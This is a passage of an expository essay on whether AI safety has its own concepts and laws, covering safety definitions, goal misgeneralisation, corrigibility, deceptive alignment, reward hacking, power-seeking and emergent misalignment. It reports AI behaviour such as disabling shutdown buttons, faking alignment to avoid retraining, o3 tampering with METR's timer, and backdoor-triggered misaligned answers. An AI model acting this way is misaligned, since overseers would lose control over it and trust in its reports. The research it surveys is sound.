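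Their argument is about which concept of AI safety would best serve two purposes, explaining why the field's central topics belong together and helping to reduce harm. It doesn't depend on how people currently use the term. On the first purpose, they point out that much of the central technical work, such as making models resist inputs designed to fool them, concerns present systems as much as future ones. A definition that mentioned only future catastrophes would leave this work out for no good reason. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in the text they learned from.

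For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent should do better than communities that rule some projects out in advance. They argue that this community would not neglect catastrophic risks, because work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it turned out to prevent the most harm.

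The point about central topics seems right, but the comparison of communities is nearly true by construction. It assumes that researchers can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. If they can't, a community with a narrower remit might do better because it knows its subject. The shared cause of hate speech and bomb instructions is also in the training data, so the link between the two harms comes from machine learning rather than from a theory of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that AI safety work generally assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and that someone could measure whether it happened. Their definition marks out a field, but it needs a notion of harm from elsewhere.

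*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science's usual definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the harms that count are those to human health, property and the environment. International standards for electronic safety systems use much the same idea.

Fearnley and Habli argue that in AI, the concept of safety has undergone "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, a word researchers in the 1970s used for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later spread horizontally to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act. Fearnley and Habli say AI safety has spread horizontally to systemic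 injustice and existential risk, and vertically to effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress. They think it can encourage developers to spell out which harms they have considered, but they also warn that if everything becomes a safety issue, the concept may become "operationally meaningless". They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination. People who already think the field too broad will find support in the paper, though it does not make that claim.

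Their history is less convincing for existential risk than for injustice. Human extinction counts as harm to human health under any reading of the original definition, so mainly the cause and how speculative it is are new. They add that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency, which does go beyond that definition. The arguments about superintelligence also began outside safety science, so what looks like one concept broadening may partly be two groups starting to use the same word.

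Even the original definition of safety is hard to transfer to AI. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* (Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond) reports on a January 2023 workshop on why people could not agree on what safety in AI means. It is fairly clear whether an aircraft is safe, but an AI system might count as safe if it harms nobody, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or even could do less harm than that in future. A driverless taxi that kills fewer people than human drivers do would be safe compared with what it replaces, but it would not meet the standard of harming nobody.

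"Safety" is therefore a borrowed concept, whichever of these papers is right about how broad it should be. Engineers defined it without reference to loss functions, and AI researchers have added to the list of harms it covers. The longer list probably makes a single theory of safety less likely, because an anxious chatbot user, a biased hiring decision and human extinction may have very little in common except that an AI system is involved.

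### Goal misgeneralisation

More technical concepts might be better examples of concepts that belong to safety theory. CoinRun is a simple video game that machine learning researchers designed to measure how well agents generalise. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level and a single coin at the far right, with obstacles in between. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates as many different levels as the researchers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

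In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin.

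Raw scores can hide this by looking like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a separate experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, and the trained agent's 3.63-point lead may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

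Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents had instead learned to "go right" or to "go to the wall at the end". They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it kept going. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. The two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, at least in this case.

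Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralises a goal in a new setting if all of the following hold:

- its capabilities include the ones it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

"Goal Misgeneralization" defines a model as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well. It defines the model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or want anything. In one of the paper's tests, the language model Gopher was given a prompt with ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before working out a sum. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has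 no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

The CoinRun experiment involves distribution shift, but the concept of goal misgeneralisation also distinguishes an agent that loses its skills after a shift from one that uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and collected one penalty after another. This was considerably worse than doing nothing, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

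The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of how the world changes and of reward. A more accurate world model should help the agent act competently in new settings. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal. Someone who thought only in terms of distribution shift would have little reason to expect a more accurate world model to do harm.

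Goal misgeneralisation is a real addition, but one within machine learning. Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalisation failures and formally describe it as underspecification, which machine learning researchers already study. Their definition uses data, a scoring function and tuning.

The word "intended" may express something that machine learning has no concept for, but machine learning, too, always depends on people for the right answers. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the agent was supposed to collect lines or yellow things, and the training data fit both goals. An image classifier's errors likewise depend on somebody's labels, and "error" is still considered a machine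 learning concept.

The concept also has limits. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict which goal a model will learn, only that more than one is possible. And real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have wrongly extended "be informative" from innocent questions to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that answer. If so, the fault lay in the reward, as in reward hacking, and not in how the model generalised.

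### Corrigibility

The emergency stop is an old idea in engineering. It works partly because a lathe can't foresee that someone is about to press the button. Corrigibility is the property that would keep such a button useful on a machine that can foresee it. Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the concept to the research literature in *Corrigibility*, a paper of 2015, with four conditions:

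1. The system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A simple utility maximiser, meaning an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score under a fixed utility function, fails the first condition. Suppose the agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down beforehand, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected score of 5. Disabling it has an expected score of 9 if doing so carries a 1-point penalty. The agent therefore disables the button, even though its utility function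 gives survival no value of its own.

Paying the agent to shut down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, its best plan is to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction that makes the two outcomes equal. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal task and U_S the one for shutting down. The agent then maximises

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

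U = U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], if somebody does

where E stands for the expected value. In the example, shutting down now also counts as 10, so disabling the button would cost 1 and gain nothing. But the agent has no reason to keep the button working either. If the button breaks and a repair costs 0.1, the agent leaves it broken, which goes against the third condition. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

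*The Off-Switch Game*, a later paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, changed the assumptions by making the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a person who knows which case it is and will press the switch only when the action is bad, waiting is worth 6, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone. This reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the agent does better by ignoring the person once e passes 0.4. The reason also disappears if the agent becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, about what people want.

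The philosopher Elliott Thornley took a different approach in *The Shutdown Problem*. He proved that agents meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. He proposed building an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs, which would have no reason to give anything up to change when it stops. He and several colleagues later trained small agents in grid worlds with a reward that falls if an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to do their task well while choosing the length roughly at random. This result is encouraging, but these agents are far simpler than a system that could persuade its operators not to press the button.

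Machine learning can supply ways to train for corrigibility, as Thornley's experiments do, but the concept doesn't seem to reduce to loss, data and generalisation. The utility maximiser in the example has perfect information about its utility function and makes no errors on new inputs, and a programmer could have written it by hand. One could try defining corrigibility as a low failure rate on shutdown tests, but deciding what the tests should cover would still require Soares's conditions or something like them.

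The problem looks new, although the tools used on it come from other fields, mostly decision theory. People who design incentives usually take an agent's preferences as fixed and try to work around them, whereas here the designers want the agent to accept having its preferences replaced. It is less clear how relevant the negative results are to current systems. A trained network may not behave much like a utility maximiser, though the four conditions would still apply to it.

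*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even if developers specify human welfare as the goal, training may produce a different goal that gives the system an incentive to get around a human veto.

### Deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues named deceptive alignment in the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A model that has learned to search for ways to achieve an objective of its own might act as if it shared its developers' objective in order to avoid modification. They thought this would require the model to care about what happens after its parameters change, to understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

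The definition attributes a goal, an understanding of training and an expectation about the future to a neural network. A well-known defence of such attributions is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, it is reasonable to treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so is a good way to predict what it will do. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without needing to settle what goes on inside it.

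Langosco and colleagues turned a version of this idea into a calculation. They compared how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path through a small grid. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is that it is a device following a fixed policy. For an agent that reliably went to the wrong place, the negative log-probability (lower is better) was 14.1 under the first hypothesis and 30 under the second, so the goal explained the path better. For an agent that got lost, the figures were 72 and 69, so the fixed policy was a slightly better explanation. Talk of goals can therefore be more than a figure of speech, although the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

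Deceptive alignment needs more than this. Shah and colleagues imagine two intelligent systems that behave identically during training. One does the task as its designers intended. The other pursues a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. By their definition, the behaviour of both systems is consistent with the intended goal until the second acts on its hidden one. To say that the second system was deceptive all along is to make a claim about something inside it. The term "internally represented goals", which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* introduces partly to cover systems without an explicit reward model, fits this case better.

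We can still draw predictions from an attribution of this kind. Suppose two models behave well in testing and badly after release. The first learned to behave well only when a prompt contains a formatting quirk that happened to appear in every test. The second behaves badly after release because it predicts that nobody will retrain it. If both models then see good evidence that a conversation is part of training, in a prompt without the quirk, only the second should start behaving well.

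A supporter of the applied view could correctly say that this model simply responds to a different feature of its input, namely evidence of training. But that evidence might be a date, a news report or an engineer's overheard remark, which have nothing in common except what they imply about training. Fodor raised a similar difficulty about money. It therefore seems reasonable to hypothesise that a model has beliefs and goals, provided that we weigh this hypothesis against simpler ones such as the formatting quirk. Bad behaviour after release isn't enough to establish it.

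Much of the concept is familiar from human life. An employee may work hard during a probation period to avoid losing the job and stop afterwards, which people can understand without machine learning. The unfamiliar part is that training can change a model's goal. The model in Hubinger's account behaves well so that its developers will not train it to want something else.

### Human values

Alignment researchers often describe their aim as matching AI systems to human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject to see what "human values" meant. They judged that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only about one in ten specified whose values they were discussing.

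Preferences enter through the training method. A person, or increasingly another model, compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers then look for numerical scores that would explain the choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, which many of these methods use, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If 75% of raters choose A, the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If half the raters feel strongly that A is right and the other half feel just as strongly that B is, the scores are equal, exactly as they would be if nobody cared and everyone tossed a coin. A deep disagreement about values and complete indifference give the same result.

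The idea that choices reveal what people want comes from economics, as Smart and colleagues point out. They argue that the field adopted it without much thought about the alternatives and has largely ignored anthropology, which has probably studied human values in the most detail. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT acknowledges that its procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

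Smart and colleagues drew their percentages from a sample that was likely to contain many preference methods. They began with four influential papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and collected others from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising because the standard training method has it built in. The annotators also found some questions hard to answer consistently. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22 on whether a paper defines value, and was 0.47 on whether it treats values as preferences or principles.

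A team doesn't need a theory of value to show that one training method follows raters' choices more closely than another, so some papers may not need to define the term. But such a result is about raters' choices, and extending it to human values requires an argument that most of these papers apparently don't give. This literature has borrowed the concept of value from other fields, but rather selectively.

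The table gives the result of the test for each concept.

| Concept | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Borrowed | Safety science already defined it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. AI researchers have widened the range of harms. |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Reducible | Training data, a scoring function and tuning are enough to define it. It usefully separates skilful failures from clumsy ones. |
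| Corrigibility | New, with borrowed tools | The problem arises even for an agent that has learned perfectly. Decision theory supplies the methods, but not the aim of an agent that accepts changes to its own preferences. |
| Deceptive alignment | Partly new | Good behaviour under observation is a familiar human strategy. Protecting a goal from training is not. The concept applies only if models have internal goals and can take their own training into account. |
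| Human values | Borrowed | The working version is mostly the economist's notion of preference, which leaves out much of what other fields mean by values. |

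## Whether safety theory has general laws

Soares and his colleagues could state what corrigibility requires, but nobody can say how often trained systems will meet those conditions, or which changes in training would make them stop. Predicting either would take a law, and AI safety has several general statements that might qualify. Some are theorems proved from definitions, and others are regularities measured in trained models. Whether any of them is a law depends partly on how strictly we use the word.

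### Three accounts of a law

On the strictest account, a law is a true universal statement. Philosophers usually also require it to cover what would happen in cases that never arise. For example, there is probably no solid gold sphere more than a mile wide, but only because nobody has made one. There is no such sphere of enriched uranium either, because it would explode long before it got that big. Only the statement about uranium meets the further requirement, since it would stay true even if somebody tried to make the sphere.

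Very few generalisations outside physics are this strict. Gresham's law says that bad money drives out good, but it may fail if shopkeepers are free to refuse the bad money. Fodor accepted that the laws of the special sciences generally have exceptions. On his more lenient account, a law only has to hold other things being equal. Such a law risks being empty unless its defenders say which other things matter. Otherwise, nobody could refute "more capable systems hack their rewards more, other things being equal", because its defenders could dismiss every counterexample as a case where other things were not equal.

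The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), instead asks whether a generalisation still holds when somebody intervenes. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one. By contrast, if you double the force on a spring, it stretches twice as far, and this relation (Hooke's law) holds until you pull hard enough to deform the metal. Woodward calls such a relation invariant over a range of interventions. Invariance comes in degrees, and on his view a generalisation can have exceptions and still explain things, if it holds under some interventions.

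Woodward's account suits engineered systems, because an engineer mostly wants to know what a change will do and how far to trust the answer. It also suggests judging each candidate law by how many kinds of system it covers, which changes it holds under, and whether it makes quantitative predictions. The field each candidate comes from also matters for deciding whether safety theory is a separate discipline.

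### Proxy rewards and hackability

A theorem cannot turn out to be false in the way that a measured regularity can. But its assumptions may not match a real system, or it may hold and still give an engineer very little information.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each thing it might do. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect to earn, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

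J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Policy π scores higher than π′ on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy and the owner's values are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because leaving out only the kitchen can't reverse the order of two cleaning plans.

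The same pair of rewards becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first robot earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, and the second earns 0.9 and 1.9, so switching from the second robot's behavior to the first's raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one.

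Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the trivial cases where one reward is the same for every policy or the two rank all policies identically. Each expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so both are linear in the same frequencies, like two tilted planes above one floor. If the planes tilt in different directions, some step always goes up on one and down on the other. Stochastic policies matter because they allow small steps in every direction, whereas the robot with only eight cleaning plans has to jump from one to another.

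The result still holds among only the policies whose reward is within any fixed margin of the best, and among only those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much depends on the choice of set by proving that a certain proxy is not hackable when the comparison covers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best according to the proxy.

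The theorem holds without exception when the environment is finite and the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It does not involve neural networks or any particular training method. But it predicts very little because, as Skalse and colleagues put it, hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair counts as hackable even if the only policy that exposes the flaw is one nobody would ever reach. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who tested deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Presumably all nine proxies were hackable in the formal sense, so no one could have used the theorem to predict which five would lead to hacking.

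Safety researchers supplied the definition, but the proof is linear algebra applied to reinforcement learning, and a machine learning theorist would easily recognise it.

### Power-seeking

The instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, was an informal argument for years. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of it into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, then study how the best policy changes with the reward. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best score it could get from there, averaged over many possible rewards.

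Suppose an agent can either go left and shut down permanently, or go right and settle in either of two other states. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutting down earns 1/2 per step on average. Going right lets the agent pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so it gives the agent more power.

Going right is also the best choice under more reward assignments than shutting down. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by going right. If the right-hand path led to 1,000 end states with different rewards, shutting down would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

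The general theorem applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. If we rearrange any reward among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements will favour the action with more options as favour the other. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that optimises its long-run average reward tends to avoid being killed immediately, even under most rewards unrelated to the game's score.

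"Most" here refers to a count of arrangements, which has no direct connection with the rewards developers choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise.

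Later work has weakened the assumption of optimality. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argued that a decision procedure only has to be retargetable, not optimal, for the result to hold. A procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it towards many different outcomes. Their argument covers many imperfect agents, but it still relies on counting goals.

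In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis. He supposed that an agent's desires were picked at random and asked which choices would then be rational. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and leaving more choices open later. The last bias agrees with the findings of Turner and colleagues. But he found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as resource acquisition or self-improvement, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

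In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates claims that discussions of the thesis often conflate. One is that power would help an agent achieve many goals, and another is that many agents will pursue power. A much stronger claim is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the power-seeking theorems do not establish the strongest claim.

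This distinction seems right, though some of Thorstad's supporting evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, o3 also gave the right answer, and it cheated anyway.

The power-seeking theorem is mathematically rigorous, but applied to real systems it describes a tendency that holds other things being equal, and its defenders have not said exactly which other things. Nobody can use it to calculate how likely a particular model is to resist being shut down. It belongs more clearly to AI safety than the hackability theorem does, because the question it addresses came from the old arguments about agents. Even so, Turner and colleagues mention a related theory in economics, turnpike theory, which studies why certain paths of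 accumulation tend to be optimal.

### What no checker can do

Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever do something harmful.

Suppose such a checker existed, and that the harmful act is sending a certain command. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P with its output switched off and then, if P ever finishes, sends the command. Q is harmful exactly when P finishes. The checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. Henry Gordon Rice published the general version in 1953. For any property of what programs compute, if some programs have it and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide in every case whether a program has it.

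Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not prevent engineers from writing a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did this in 2009. Engineers can also restrict themselves to a programming language in which every program is certain to finish, or use a checker that sometimes rejects safe programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

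A single pass through a neural network always finishes, so the difficulty there is mostly cost. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible prompts of only ten tokens, far too many to try. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, collects results on whether cleverer methods could help. Checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of work in the worst cases. Several results from 2025 and 2026 concern safety directly:

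- Yao (2025) identified settings in which checking a flexible policy against a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete, a closely related kind of difficulty.
- Agarwal (2026) showed that checking an alignment property over all inputs is at least as hard as NP-complete problems for simple feed-forward networks, and impossible in general for architectures that can run any program. A finite number of tests cannot generally settle the matter either if the range of inputs is unlimited.
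- Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models with harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering the output is intractable.
- Mattsson and colleagues (2026) used a game-theoretic model to show that if an AI system cannot tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest also helps the malicious.

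Großmann concludes that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify, but argues that anyone who wants a general guarantee has to deal with the worst case. That is fair, but many people who work on verification want something narrower, such as Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann replies that its guarantees are only as good as the world model and the specification, but aircraft certificates have the same limitation and people still find them worth having.

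These theorems have the widest scope of all the candidates, and no improvement in training will overturn them. They are useful because they show that a universal checker is impossible, which steers researchers towards systems that are easy to check. But they describe the limits of checking, not how AI systems behave, so they do not predict that any particular model will fail. They also come from the theory of computation, though Gan and colleagues count the bounds of safety guarantees among the open challenges for the theory of language models.

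### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation formula

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that turned down their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. The law is false as a universal statement. Sprinters have aimed at faster times over 100 metres for more than a century, and the times still measure how fast they run.

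David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant made the law more precise in 2018 by separating four mechanisms, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to language models:

- In the regressional kind, the measure is true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for luck. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. More selection still helps, but half as much as the scores suggest.
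- In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for unusual ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point and worse beyond it.
- In the causal kind, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- In the adversarial kind, the system manipulates the measure itself. When o3 disabled the synchronisation step that METR's timer depended on, it did something very like this.

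Gao and colleagues then measured the effect. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to study its mistakes would have been too expensive, so the team replaced people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They used a proxy to select answers and checked the results against the gold model.

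The simplest way to select is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far this moves the output away from what the model would normally write, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this number, the true reward follows

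R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, so true reward peaks where d is 2, at a value of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

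With these values, a developer should stop at about 147 samples. The proxy's score keeps rising long after that, so someone watching only the score would see nothing wrong.

The team settled on the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Nobody has tested it on anything like the 24 million samples in the last row. The values of α and β also change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so researchers can predict the best achievable reward for a proxy of a different size. This is close to what Woodward asks for, because someone can change the number of samples or the proxy and the true reward changes as expected. Simon and colleagues count similar regularities among the "simple empirical laws" of learning mechanics and compare them with Hooke's and Kepler's laws.

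The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, for which Gao and colleagues needed a different equation, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so distance from the original model is not a general measure of how hard a system is optimising. They found both equations by trying different forms, and no theory at the time explained why those forms fit.

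Some later evidence extends the pattern to direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model and so might not have shown it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning equation fitted their results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

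Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data. If a proxy learns from M comparisons between answers, and K is the limit on KL divergence, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They treat the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws beats the average by about σ√(2 ln N) when N is large, so each further improvement takes many more draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, which limits how good a choice from them can be. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

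In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve accounted for 97–99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels were noiseless, and 95–96% when added noise reversed about a third of them. A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape.

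This result makes part of the regularity look like ordinary statistics, since the argument would apply to anyone who picks the best of many options using limited comparisons. It explains why true reward rises and where the rise should stop, but not why true reward then falls, which has only been measured.

Other evidence suggests the fall doesn't always follow the same curve. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, whereas the formula's curve bends gradually. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested their formulas against human judgement. Gao and colleagues also warned in 2022 that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the scaling laws might break down once models could. Models like o3 can now tamper with a scoring program, so the formula may be least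 reliable for such models, which are the ones people most want to apply it to.

### Emergent misalignment

Goodhart described over-optimisation in general terms long before anyone measured it, but researchers measured emergent misalignment before there was a general description of it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

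On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected anything like this.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed aligned, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't cause the misalignment, and what the request implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. In another version, the training code contained flaws only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the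 time with the phrase and almost never without it, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the problem.

Other teams soon reproduced and extended the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in three families of models, including a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Their misalignment rates reached about 40%, whereas Betley and colleagues had found about 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Soligo and colleagues identified a direction in one misaligned model's internal activity and used it to suppress misalignment in models trained on different data. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features resembling a toxic persona, which helped predict whether a model would turn out misaligned. They also restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless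 examples.

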